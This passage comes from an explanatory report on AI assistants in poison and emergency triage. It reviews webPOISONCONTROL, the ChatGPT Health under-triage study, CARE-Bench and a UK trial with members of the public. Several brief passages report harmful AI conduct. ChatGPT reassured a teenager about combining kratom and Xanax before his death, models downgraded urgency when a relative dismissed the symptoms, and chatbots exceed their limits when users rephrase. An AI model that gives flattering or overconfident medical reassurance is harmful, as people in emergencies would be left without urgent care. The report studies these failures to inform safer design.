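Specialists did not necessarily send a third of seriously ill patients home, because they can expect a mild outcome and still send someone to hospital, and some of these patients may have been in hospital already. But the first call clearly leaves a lot unknown, which is a good reason to ring back. An AI assistant that gives advice once and never hears from the user again would have to be more accurate than the specialists to be equally safe.

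A simple rule can prevent some of the specialists' mistakes. *Reduction of medical error by introduction of a new clinical management protocol* (Seifert, Boyer and colleagues, 2005) reports on a poison centre that introduced a protocol for intentional exposures. Staff had to recommend a paracetamol blood test in every such case, record the result, and follow up in time for it to matter. They missed each of these steps significantly less often in the 206 cases reviewed from after the change than in the 205 from before it.

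The rule makes sense because people who have harmed themselves may hide what they took. The protocol therefore relies on a blood test for intentional exposures, while the guideline relies on the father's count of the tablets in the toddler's case.

In the study, two specialists picked out possible errors, and a medical reviewer confirmed 71% of them before the protocol and 29% afterwards. These are shares of the flagged cases, so they don't measure the centre's overall error rate. The errors that became less common were also failures to do what the new protocol required, so the study is good evidence that staff complied but only indirect evidence that patients did better.

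### A poison centre without a specialist

webPOISONCONTROL is a website and phone app that applies fixed rules with no human involved. The National Capital Poison Center, which owns it, launched it at the end of 2014. Toxicologists wrote more than 1,200 sets of rules for it, each covering an ingredient, and linked them to a database of 41,000 products.

In the version that the centre first tested, the user had to confirm that the patient:

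- was between 6 months and 79 years old
- was a person and not a pet
- was not pregnant or suicidal
- had no symptoms and no serious illness
- had swallowed only one substance

The user then entered age, sex, product, amount, time since swallowing and, if needed, weight. The tool gave advice to stay at home, go to an emergency department or ring a poison centre. Users advised to stay at home also got a list of symptoms to watch for. The tool's dose limits for the public were often lower than those it gave specialists, presumably because a specialist can question a doubtful answer.

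The centre's evaluation, *webPOISONCONTROL* (2016), covers 9,256 cases from the first year or so, three-quarters of them involving children under six. The tool advised 73% to stay at home, 25% to ring a poison centre and 2% to go to an emergency department. The median time to an answer was 4.1 minutes, about as long as a call to a poison centre takes. This figure excludes cases in which the user paused for more than ten minutes.

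A toxicologist reviewed every case and found that the tool had followed its rules and calculated correctly each time. Human call-takers don't manage this, but you would expect it of a working computer program. The review doesn't show that the limits were right or that parents entered the right number of tablets.

The outcomes are better evidence of safety. Of the 6,787 patients the tool advised to stay at home, 2,118 had some follow-up. Most had no effects, 29 had moderate effects, and none had a major effect or died. Hospitals admitted two, an 8-year-old who had taken an ADHD drug and an adult who had taken a thyroid medicine. During follow-up, the tool advised 26 people to ring a poison centre or go to an emergency department instead.

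With no serious outcomes in about 2,100 cases, the true rate could still be as high as one in 700, even if the people who responded were typical. They may not have been, since a parent with a child in intensive care is unlikely to fill in a web form. Telephone centres have the same problem, and followed up only 30% of similar cases in early 2015. Ten years later, *Our research*, a page on the owner's website, still lists studying the clinical impact of online triage and refining its thresholds as active projects.

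### Specialists and two online tools on 800 cases

In *How Well do Online Triage Systems Agree with a Poison Control Call* (2026), Chary, Reid and Litovitz compared the advice of specialists at a poison centre with that of two online tools, webPOISONCONTROL and PoisonHelp. The study came from webPOISONCONTROL's owner, which was therefore evaluating its own tool alongside a competitor's, run by America's Poison Centers.

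The researchers screened 1,274 cases and excluded 474. In 152 of these, the patient was already on the way to hospital. Another 135 involved self-harm and 96 involved several substances. The rest involved people over 79 (47), babies under six months (15), pregnant women (7), an unknown substance (16) or an unknown age (6). Toxicologists then entered the remaining 800 cases into both tools.

| Tool's advice | Specialist chose home (740) | Specialist chose hospital (60) |
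|---|---|---|
| webPOISONCONTROL: home | 496 | 3 |
| webPOISONCONTROL: hospital | 9 | 5 |
| webPOISONCONTROL: ring a poison centre | 235 | 52 |
| PoisonHelp: home | 137 | 1 |
| PoisonHelp: ring a poison centre | 603 | 59 |

The tools agreed poorly with the specialists as measured by Cohen's kappa, the usual statistic, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. webPOISONCONTROL scored 0.22 and PoisonHelp scored 0.03. But every "ring a poison centre" recommendation counted as a disagreement, because the specialists worked at the poison centre and could not give that answer. When webPOISONCONTROL chose between home and hospital, it agreed with the specialist in 501 of 513 cases (98%).

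PoisonHelp referred 83% of cases, compared with 36% for webPOISONCONTROL, probably because PoisonHelp doesn't collect the amount or the patient's weight. Without these details, it can't distinguish a toddler who has swallowed one tablet from one who has swallowed ten, so it can clear only substances that are fairly harmless at any likely dose. Collecting both allowed webPOISONCONTROL to send home more than three times as many people, with a similar share of disagreements.

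webPOISONCONTROL left three people at home whom the specialist had sent to hospital. Chary and colleagues attribute two of these to over-triage by the specialist and the third to a psychiatric evaluation that wasn't urgent. They were judging their own tool, but the explanations are plausible. In the other direction, the tool sent nine people to hospital whom the specialist had kept at home. Five had taken a double dose of something, and two were adults who had taken opioids and had no naloxone, the antidote, within reach. I would want the cautious answer for the last two, and a specialist might reasonably have given it.

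These results probably overstate how well both tools perform. All the cases came from one centre, and toxicologists know how to identify a product and estimate an amount, while a parent with a crying child and an incomplete label will make more mistakes.

### What a phone call saves

Poison centres keep many people out of hospital who would otherwise have gone. Researchers at Rutgers University reviewed the cases of 348 children under six whose families had taken them to New Jersey emergency departments without calling the poison centre or being sent by a professional. Toxicologists saw only the information a parent could have given by phone. They concluded that 38% of the children definitely didn't need to go and another 27% probably didn't, according to *Calling the Poison Center Could Prevent Many ER Visits For Young Kids*. A 1983 study put the share of unnecessary visits at 63%.

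In *Poisoning Prevention, Treatment, and Detection as Public Health Investments*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Metz, Marsolais and colleagues (2026) estimate that every dollar poison centres spend produces $16.77 in benefits, for a total of $3.1 billion a year. Under other methods and assumptions, the return ranged from about $13 to $29 per dollar. America's Poison Centers commissioned and paid for the study.

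The largest saving in healthcare costs is $825 million from avoided emergency department visits. Metz and colleagues calculated this by assuming that 45% of the people whom centres managed outside a healthcare facility would otherwise have gone to an emergency department. The 45% is the average of nine sources, most of them based on what callers said they would have done without the service. The answers ranged from 22% in Washington State to 70% in an Arizona study. Callers who have just had good advice may overstate how likely they were to go to hospital. At 22%, the saving would fall to about $400 million.

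Another $725 million comes from shorter hospital stays, though RAND calls the evidence for this mixed. But even if the true benefit were only a quarter of RAND's estimate, poison centres would still return more than $4 for each dollar spent.

For an AI assistant, the more useful comparison is between the cost of a poison centre call and that of a hospital visit. Centres had about $175 million for their essential work in 2024 and handled 2.4 million cases, or roughly $70 a case. RAND puts an emergency department visit that doesn't lead to admission at $1,336, so a tool can refer about 18 people to a poison centre for the price of sending one to hospital. Referral to a specialist is a cheap way to be cautious, whereas telling every worried parent to go to the emergency department would lose most of what poison centres save. This assumes that callers follow the specialist's advice.

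### Tests of AI on poisoning

AI models have learned a good deal of toxicology. Brown, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Accuracy of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Complex Toxic Exposures*, gave seven models 25 rare or complicated poisoning cases. Each model diagnosed between 88% and 96% of them correctly, and the best got only two more right than the worst. The models were also good at recommending tests and initial treatment, though one model sometimes gave specific drug doses that needed careful checking.

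The models can also explain poisoning clearly. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Emergency Toxicology*, a review, cites studies in which ChatGPT's answers were often indistinguishable from those of clinical toxicologists. It also warns that people reporting their own poisoning may be vague about the time, the dose and the substance. Establishing these facts is much of a poison specialist's work.

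First-aid tests come closer to what the public would ask. *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Models in First-Aid Scenario Recognition and Management* (West, Edwards and colleagues, 2025) presented each of five emergencies, including an opioid overdose, three times to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both models got full marks for recognising the problem and judging its urgency. On first-aid advice, Claude scored 2.0 out of 2 and GPT-4o 1.5. Much stronger models have since replaced both, but a single overdose case would be weak evidence of how any model handles poisoning.

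An assistant that applied a dose rule would first have to extract the facts from a conversation. In one test, researchers gave GPT-4, an older model, transcripts of real calls from hospitals to a poison centre, and it put 91% of the data points into tables correctly. Still, an error in about one item in eleven would matter if the item was the child's weight, because the advice could be wrong even if the arithmetic was correct.

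Language models may do best where standard treatments exist. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation of Initial Senior Physician Ward Round Records* compared notes on poisoned patients written by ChatGPT, DeepSeek and physicians. DeepSeek stood out on drug poisoning, which has well-established protocols. On pesticides and biological toxins such as wasp stings, where treatment varies more from patient to patient, DeepSeek roughly matched the physicians, while ChatGPT did significantly worse.

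No dose rule can handle a case where the drug is unknown. *Learning Diagnostic Reasoning for Decision Support in Toxicology* (2026) describes DeToxR, a model trained in collaboration with Munich's poison centre to work out which drugs a patient has probably taken. It combines the story of what happened with clinical measurements, which hospital doctors have but a parent at home usually doesn't.

None of these tests asks what the father with the tablets needs to know, which is whether his daughter can stay at home.

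### The boundary as the safeguard

webPOISONCONTROL's rules work partly because they apply to so few situations. Leaving aside the people already on their way to hospital, Chary and colleagues had 1,122 cases. If the tool had refused everyone else they excluded, it would have chosen between home and hospital in 513 cases, or 46%. A specialist would have dealt with the rest.

Refusing cases was also the main way webPOISONCONTROL kept people safe. Of the 60 patients whom specialists sent to hospital, it sent only five there itself and told another 52 to ring a poison centre. A version that had to choose between home and hospital every time would have needed much better rules to be as safe.

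This caution adds costs, because specialists would have kept at home 235 of the 287 people it passed on. But at about $70 each, those calls would cost about as much as a dozen emergency department visits.

The boundary is also much simpler than the toxicology behind it. People don't need a degree to say whether the patient is pregnant or took two substances. An AI assistant could use the same list of exclusions and hand over as soon as one applied, even if it reasoned freely about everything else.

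Two recent cases fall outside that boundary. Drummond describes a 19-year-old in California who died after combining kratom, a herbal drug, with Xanax. ChatGPT had assured him that the combination would smooth out his high and ease his nausea. He was asking about two substances and already felt ill, and webPOISONCONTROL's opening questions would have excluded him for either reason. In Rutgers Health's *When a pregnant woman accidentally took the wrong medicine*, an AI platform told the woman to contact a poison centre. Diane Calello, director of New Jersey's centre, praised it for recognising that it couldn't give her the individual assessment she needed. In both cases the crucial decision was whether to answer at all, though two cases can't show how often assistants get this right.

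A form can enforce its limits only if people tick the right boxes. It cannot detect when someone who has taken an overdose deliberately says it was an accident. An assistant might notice that the same user wrote an hour earlier about wanting to die. It could also answer "what if he swallowed twice as much?", which the form couldn't do in 2016, when 7.7% of users entered their case again with a different dose or another small change. But an assistant willing to discuss every variation may eventually go beyond its limits, as one poison-centre director says chatbots do when users rephrase their questions.

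The 322 cases that Chary and colleagues excluded for reasons other than a journey to hospital would make a good test of this. Testers could present each case to an assistant as a short message from a worried relative, and mention a pregnancy or second drug only if the assistant asks.

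## How well AI assistants judge urgency without a protocol

In February 2026, Nature Medicine published the best-known test of an AI assistant on emergencies. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, began testing ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health feature, on 9 January, two days after its launch. They put all the facts in one message and told the assistant not to ask for more. In 52% of its answers about clear emergencies, ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours when the patient should have gone straight to an emergency department.

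Whether these failures show that assistants need a protocol depends on why they happen. A scripted question might supply a fact the assistant lacks, but an assistant that has the facts and draws the wrong conclusion needs a rule about what to do with them.

### What ChatGPT Health got wrong

The journal's *Peer Review File*, which contains the reviewers' comments and the researchers' replies, describes the study's design. The team wrote 30 cases, from minor complaints to emergencies, in two versions each, one with only symptoms and medical history and one that added measurements such as blood test results or blood pressure. The team sent each of the 60 versions in 16 variants, changing the patient's race and gender, whether the patient had trouble getting to care, and whether a relative or friend had played the symptoms down.

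Each of the 960 answers had to include one of four letters: A for monitoring at home, B for seeing a doctor in the next few weeks, C for seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or D for going to the emergency department now. Three physicians set the right answers using published guidelines. They accepted only one letter for half the vignettes and either of two neighbouring letters for the rest.

Only four vignettes had D as the single right answer, so the 52% error rate comes from 33 wrong answers out of 64. Two of the four vignettes described a worsening asthma attack and two described diabetic ketoacidosis. The asthma vignettes accounted for 28 of the 33 errors.

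In one asthma answer, ChatGPT Health noted that the patient's carbon dioxide was slightly raised, an early sign of failing breathing, but discounted this partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences. Asking more questions wouldn't have helped, because the message already contained the warning sign. A firm rule to send anyone with an asthma attack and raised carbon dioxide to hospital might have helped. The five ketoacidosis mistakes were similar. ChatGPT Health recognised "early or mild DKA" but recommended treatment outside hospital, although the researchers consider any ketoacidosis an emergency. A written rule to send every suspected case to hospital would probably have corrected all five.

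ChatGPT Health also recommended too much care in about 65% of the 128 answers about problems that people could safely watch at home. The rate was 95% when the message contained only symptoms and history, and 34% when it included measurements. Missing information seems to have caused many of these mistakes, and asking for it could have prevented some of them. For example, a person with a sore throat can take their temperature if an assistant asks, but can't report a blood test result if they haven't had the test.

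After a reviewer pointed out how few emergencies the study contained, the team tested stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), meningitis and aortic dissection (a tear in the body's main artery), and ChatGPT Health got all 128 answers right. Adding these to the original 64 answers would lower the miss rate from about one in two to about one in six. Neither rate is a good estimate for emergencies in general, because each depends on which illnesses the team chose. The team ran the extra cases more than two weeks later, so OpenAI may have changed the model in the meantime.

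The same reviewer objected that most of the 16 variants hardly affected the answers, so the study didn't really test the assistant 960 times. An OpenAI spokesperson said the test didn't reflect how people typically use the product, according to the news report *ChatGPT Health 'under-triaged' half of medical emergencies in a new study*. Ramaswamy's team argues that real use would probably go no better, because real messages are less complete than the vignettes. That may be true of a first message, but outside the test an assistant can ask for missing details.

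### A relative who says it's nothing

ChatGPT Health was more likely to change its answer when a relative or friend in the vignette played the symptoms down, but the increase was fairly small. In the vignettes with two acceptable letters, the only ones this result covers, the share of answers that differed from the baseline rose from 3.3% to 13.3%. Those percentages alone give an odds ratio of about 4.5, compared with the published 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6). The published figure is presumably higher because the statistical model compares each vignette with its own variants.

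Of the 40 answers that changed, 21 became less urgent and 19 became more urgent. Only 3 of the 480 answers to these vignettes were less urgent than the physicians accepted. The relative's opinion had no significant effect on the clear cases, including the emergencies.

The reassuring relative had a much larger effect on another model. Fraile Navarro and colleagues at Macquarie University gave Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 all 16 variants of the ketoacidosis vignette without test results. Claude recommended emergency care in all eight variants without the relative, but in only one of the eight that included the relative. GPT-5.2 recommended it in all 16. The researchers ran each variant only once per model, and newer models have replaced both, but such a large drop is a serious failure when the condition can kill.

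This resembles the Racine dispatcher's mistake, and a protocol could well prevent it. But an assistant could ask all of the protocol's questions and still give the relative's opinion too much weight at the end, so the protocol would also have to specify what conclusion to draw from the answers.

### Crisis messages that came and went

ChatGPT Health can show users at risk of suicide a banner below its answer with a link to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. In one of the original cases, about a patient with suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 variants without test results but never when the same message included normal test results. Blood tests can't show whether someone is safe from suicide, so the team wrote more cases to see how common this was. Across 14 vignettes (seven cases in two versions each), the banner appeared in at least some variants of four and in none of the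 160 answers to the other ten.

In Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the researcher Girish Nadkarni calls the alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk" because they appeared more reliably for some lower-risk patients than for patients who had thought about a method. The sample is too small to establish an inversion. The alerts appeared for one of the six vignettes that mentioned a method and three of the eight that didn't, and the team found no systematic relationship with severity. But the alerts were unpredictable, which is a problem in itself.

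A set question about suicidal thoughts wouldn't have prevented this, because the patients had already mentioned them. The banner is the part of ChatGPT Health most like a protocol, a fixed response that should appear whenever a conversation meets certain conditions. It failed because the system didn't reliably detect those conditions, and any fixed emergency step in an assistant would have the same problem. But the study counted banners, and an answer without one may still have told the patient where to get help.

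### The same emergencies with a different answer format

Fraile Navarro and colleagues also ran all 60 vignettes, without the 16 variants, on six other models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Newer models have since replaced all six. The team kept the medical facts the same but changed the wording, the form of the answer, or both. Each model answered each emergency twice, so each vignette in the table below has 12 answers.

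| Answers recommending the emergency department now | Original wording, letter | Patient's wording, free text | Patient's wording, letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis, with test results | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 12 of 12 | 3 or 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, with measurements | 12 of 12 | 7 or 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
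| Under-triage overall | 17% | 50% | 21% |

Two AI models judged the free-text answers, and the table gives both counts where they disagreed. In every free-text miss, the assistant advised seeing someone the same day. The judges scored this as C, which officially means within 24 to 48 hours, because the scale has no letter for "today". The score makes the advice look less urgent than it was, so the 50% supports the original result less than it appears to.

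A single-letter answer also can't include conditional advice, such as going to the emergency department if a ketone reading is high. When the model answered in free text, the judges had to score its main recommendation and ignore the condition. When it could give only a letter, it had to pick one without the reading, and in these cases it usually picked the more cautious option.

In an earlier experiment by the same team, however, answering with a letter made two models look less safe. The team used its own asthma case and asked each model the same question 25 times in each format. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care 4 times with a letter and 25 times in free text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 0 and 25 times. The two Claude models were right every time in both formats. The effect of the format therefore depends on the model and the case, so a simple adjustment can't correct for it.

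Format mattered much less across all 60 vignettes. Accuracy was 82% with the original wording and a letter answer, 79% in free text, and 84% with the patient's wording and a letter answer. ChatGPT Health had scored 80% on the same basic versions and had missed only one of the four emergencies. Its 52% figure covers all 16 variants.

Physicians also disagree about the asthma cases. The physician who checked the Macquarie results thought same-day care was appropriate for a patient who could still speak in full sentences after four inhaler doses. Excluding the asthma cases, ChatGPT Health missed the emergency in 5 of 32 answers (16%), and all five were about ketoacidosis.

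None of this shows the six models were safe. The physician judged 20 of 23 sampled answers safe, but that is one person's judgment of a small sample. Someone told to be seen "today" may also decide to finish work first. The researchers collected a separate answer for each format, so they can't tell how much of the difference between formats came from changes in the advice and how much came only from the scoring. Neither they nor Ramaswamy's team let a patient reply, which is where a list of questions would be useful.

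The Macquarie team also tried written guidance, telling the models to think like an experienced clinician and to separate how serious an illness might be from how soon the patient needed care. With the guidance, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 90%, the highest result in the study, compared with 87% when it had to give a letter without the guidance. But Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 82% to 67%. Each model answered each case only once with the guidance, so the smaller changes may be noise. Gemini's fall is harder to dismiss as noise, and suggests that developers should test written guidance on each model before relying on it.

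### Advice before questions

In *CARE-Bench*, Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026) tested whether assistants ask for information when they need it. They rewrote real and mock medical consultations as short series of messages in which the patient reveals more each time. For each stage, they decided whether the assistant should ask a question, suggest self-care, recommend a non-urgent appointment or recommend urgent care. They then tested 11 models on 269 stages, first with no instructions and then with a brief instruction to be short, safe and clear about what to do.

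At 74 of those stages, the right response was to ask for more information. The models did so 19% of the time without the instruction and 33.5% of the time with it. Most often they recommended a non-urgent appointment instead. A patient who accepts that advice may close the chat before mentioning a symptom that would have changed it.

The models probably asked questions more often than these figures suggest, because each reply got only one label. When Hua and colleagues wrote "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" to GPT-5.5, it told them to sit down and sip water, gave a long list of symptoms that would justify calling 911, and then asked all its questions in a single block. The label for a reply like this may reflect the advice rather than the questions. The researchers also capped replies at about 225 words, which may have affected 14% of those without the instruction and could have removed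 questions at the end.

Even so, a dizzy person shouldn't have to read all that to find the questions. A short fixed list of questions would help more here than with ChatGPT Health's asthma mistakes. If the assistant first asked whether one side of the body was weak, a user who said yes would need to call an ambulance immediately and wouldn't need the rest of the reply. A user who had only skipped lunch and already felt better wouldn't have to read a list of stroke symptoms.

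The brief instruction had mixed effects on urgent cases, as the results for five of the models show.

| Model | Urgent cases missed, no instruction | Urgent cases missed, with instruction | False urgent advice, no instruction | False urgent advice, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16% | 10% | 18% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20% | 14% | 10% | 8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16% | 24% | 14% | 8% |
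| Gemini Flash Lite | 6% | 20% | 20% | 6% |
| Gemini Pro | 45% | 37% | 3% | 6% |

Telling GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to be safe made them miss fewer urgent cases without giving more false alarms. Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash Lite gave fewer false alarms but missed more urgent cases. Only 51 stages were urgent, so GPT-5.5's 10% miss rate is five misses, and small differences between models mean little. Urgent care here also includes same-day care, so the free-text answers that counted as misses in the Macquarie study would have counted as correct.

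With the instruction, average accuracy on the publicly released cases was 58% across all stages and 74% at the final stage, when the patient had disclosed everything. This fits the idea that better questioning would lead to better advice. But the extra information helped less than the gap suggests, because the final stages include fewer cases where the right response was to ask a question, and the models did worst on those cases.

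### People using a chatbot

Real users leave out details that a written case would include. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant read up to two of ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache, and imagined being the patient. They chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or any source they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website.

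When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the three models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. Participants using their usual sources chose the right level of care about as often, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of participants using the models.

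The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the participant's first message left out important information, and the participant added symptoms later in only seven of those. One participant with the gallstones scenario never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Any standard list of questions about abdominal pain would cover all three.

The most dangerous example involved a brain haemorrhage. Two participants described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light to GPT-4o. It told one to seek emergency care and the other, who hadn't mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, to lie down in a dark room. If GPT-4o had asked both how the headache started, it would probably have given both the right advice. A rule for how to act on the answers would be safer still, since a severe headache with a stiff neck is alarming however it starts.

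The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with about 95% when they saw the whole scenario. Asking a set list of questions might have closed most of that gap, but there was a bigger drop after the model had mentioned the condition. Participants named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, only about a third of them correct, and left participants to choose.

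A dispatch protocol ends with one instruction, which would avoid much of this confusion. A protocol would also have helped when a model recommended part of an American phone number, and then Australia's emergency number, to someone in the UK. That assistant needed the correct number for the user's country, which questions about symptoms would not have supplied.

The models' own accuracy also limits how much asking questions could help. Participants chose the right level of care about 43% of the time. If questions had drawn out every fact and everyone had followed the advice, their accuracy would have risen only to the 56% that the models achieved alone, or 65% with GPT-4o. Going higher would have required better judgement from the models or better rules.

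The participants weren't ill and were working from a page of text. A person with a real headache may describe it more fully, or may be too frightened to describe it at all. Using AI to play the patient doesn't easily solve this problem. Bean and colleagues found that simulated patients chose the right level of care 57% of the time, and that their results only weakly predicted how real people did on the same scenarios.

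That is a reason to be cautious about newer tests with simulated users. *SIM-UT* (2026) describes more than 5,000 turns of simulated conversation in several languages with ChatGPT, Claude and MedGemma, a medical model. Its simulated patients are sometimes uncooperative, which makes them more realistic than the patients in a tidy vignette. Such tests can reveal ways an assistant fails, but not how often it would fail with the public.

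### Newer models and the developers' own scores

None of these independent tests included Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 or Gemini 4. The trial with the public used models from 2024, and the *CARE-Bench* study included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which newer models have since replaced. Current models probably make fewer mistakes when they have all the facts. On the basic versions of the vignettes, even the older models in the Macquarie study chose the emergency department for ketoacidosis every time they had to answer with a letter, although Claude Opus 4.6 usually didn't choose it when a relative had played down the symptoms. It is less clear whether newer models are better at getting the facts from a frightened user.

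OpenAI's main health test, HealthBench, consists of 5,000 realistic conversations that graders score using criteria written by physicians. OpenAI reported scores of 32.0 for GPT-4o and 59.8 for its later model o3. GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, scored 58.3 after an adjustment for answer length, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The adjustment makes the comparison inexact, but the much newer model clearly doesn't lead o3 on this test. OpenAI says HealthBench is approaching a noise ceiling, meaning further progress hardly shows in the score. The test can therefore show how outdated GPT-4o is, but not whether GPT-6 Astra recognises emergencies better than o3.

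Emergency referral is one of HealthBench's themes, but the system card gives no separate score for it. An assistant could score well overall by explaining cholesterol results clearly and still miss heart attacks. HealthBench's public evaluation code can report scores by theme, though this option is off by default, and developers could use it to publish the emergency score with little extra work.

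For OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians wrote replies to representative health conversations, and a separate panel compared these with replies from several models. The panel found that GPT-5.5 Instant, which OpenAI gave to free users in May 2026, missed fewer warning signs or necessary referrals than the physicians and less often failed to ask for context it needed. The result is encouraging because it compares the model with the people whose judgement it would be imitating. But the text gives no rates, and representative conversations probably include few emergencies. The physicians were also replying in writing, whereas a call-taker can keep asking until the answer is clear.

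OpenAI also tests how its models respond to self-harm in long simulated conversations. It reports that GPT-6 Astra complied with OpenAI's policies in a larger share of replies than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This measure doesn't show whether the crisis banner now appears when it should.

A model's score may not describe the answer a user gets. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with a safety filter that passed flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions* (Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues, 2026) examines how this affected ordinary health questions. If the filter flags a question about an overdose, the user gets the older model's judgement of how urgent it is.

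### Confidence as a warning sign

ChatGPT Health's average confidence was 79% for correct answers and 76% for wrong ones, and the difference disappeared once Ramaswamy's team accounted for how hard each vignette was. Letting it use its judgement when it is sure and hand over when it isn't would therefore probably not limit mistakes, because that works only if an assistant is less confident when it is wrong.

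*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports a similar result. The chatbots rated their confidence as high in 95.6% of answers, including all 23 in which they under-triaged a psychiatric emergency. If confidence were unrelated to accuracy, about 22 of those 23 would be rated high. An assistant therefore can't rely on its stated confidence to decide when to hand over. It would need a rule based on the situation, such as webPOISONCONTROL's rule of referring anyone who is pregnant or has swallowed two substances.

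## How reliably an AI assistant can carry out a protocol, and who would check it

The simplest way for a developer to make an assistant follow a protocol for a collapsed patient is to write the protocol into the prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before the user's message. The model then has to recognize when the protocol applies, keep track of the current step and interpret each reply.

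One protocol fits easily into a prompt, but three dozen make it very long. The developer can instead store the protocols in a database and have the system fetch the one that matches the user's problem. Engineers call this retrieval. It shortens the prompt, but the system may fetch the wrong protocol.

The developer can also put the protocol's steps in an ordinary program instead of leaving them to the model. The program decides which question comes next, and the model only words the question and interprets the reply. This prevents the model from skipping required questions, but it also gives the model less room to help when a case doesn't fit the protocol.

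### A system built on 100 flowcharts

Liu and colleagues built a self-triage system on 100 American Medical Association flowcharts. It combines retrieval with a program and uses three agents, which choose the chart, interpret replies and phrase the questions. The retrieval agent compares the user's age, sex and opening sentence with descriptions of the charts and passes the ten closest to a language model, which picks one. The decision agent labels whether each reply is on topic, whether it answers the question, whether it means yes or no, and whether the user sounds unsure.

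To test the choice of chart, the researchers had four language models write opening statements for imaginary patients. The system picked the right chart 84.66% of the time. It often went wrong when a statement mentioned two related symptoms, such as chest pain and shortness of breath. The initial search, from which the language model then chose, put the right chart in its top three 95.29% of the time. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest showing users the three closest charts as well as the recommended one. That could work for someone with a rash, but the son in the kitchen shouldn't have to choose between charts.

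Real users would probably get the right chart less often than the simulated patients did. The models wrote each patient statement from the name and description of a particular chart, and the search then compared that statement with the charts' descriptions. Real users wouldn't have a chart's description to work from. Even for the simulated patients, accuracy ranged from about 80% to 91% depending on which model wrote the statements, and it was lower for vaguer statements.

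The decision agent handled 99.10% of 37,200 simulated replies acceptably. Acceptable handling included asking again when the reply was already clear, which wastes time but doesn't send the user to the wrong step. The dangerous failure is when the system confidently mistakes a yes for a no and moves on. This happened with 1.89% of brief replies, such as "Nope", but only 0.35% of replies that gave some detail. An assistant could avoid such misreadings by showing "yes" and "no" buttons, although users can still press the wrong one.

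Vague replies are riskier than the test's 0.31% rate of confident misreadings suggests. The test counted a reply that leaned towards yes as correctly read if the system took it as a definite yes. The system took vague replies as definite, in the direction they leaned, 23% of the time. If the question is whether the father is breathing normally, "sort of" leans towards yes, and taking it as a yes is how the call-takers in Perth missed cardiac arrests. An emergency protocol would need its own scoring, in which only a clear yes counts as a yes.

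### How small errors add up

A misreading rate of 1.89% matters more in a long conversation. If errors are independent, the chance of getting through ten brief replies without a confident misreading is 0.9811¹⁰, or about 83%. The system must also start on the right chart, which lowers the chance of getting both the chart and the replies right to 0.8466 × 0.83, or about 70%. If all ten replies gave some detail, the chance of getting both right would be about 82%.

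The errors may not be independent. Suppose they all came from the tenth of users whose phrasing the model handles badly. The model would misread 18.9% of their replies, and nearly nine in ten of these users would have at least one reply misread. Only about 9% of all conversations would be affected, fewer than if the errors were independent, but the same people would repeatedly get bad advice. They might well include people writing in a second language.

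An error in following the charts doesn't always change the advice. A man with chest pain who is assessed with the chart for breathlessness may still be told to go to an emergency department. An assistant can also follow a chart perfectly and give bad advice if the chart is out of date, and these charts come from a book published in 2011.

Shorter protocols give a model fewer chances to misread a reply confidently. With two questions instead of ten, the chance of at least one confident misreading falls to under 4%, and two questions are enough in the case of the collapsed father. To keep that chance below 1% over ten questions, a model would have to misread no more than about one reply in a thousand.

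Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now outdated model, so current assistants probably misread fewer replies. But the patients were simulated, and real people may be harder to understand. The system also can't detect when it has chosen the wrong chart or misread an answer, and a better model alone wouldn't fix that.

### Choosing the protocol before the facts are in

Ambulance records show how hard it can be to choose a protocol early. *Adaptive Sequence Modeling for Progressive Emergency Medical Service Protocol Prediction* (Gunawardena, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to predict which of 82 treatment protocols an American ambulance crew had recorded. The model was right 20.72% of the time with only the information available at dispatch, and 59.31% of the time once it also had the crew's observations, measurements and impressions. With that added information,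 the recorded protocol was among its top three predictions in 80% of cases.

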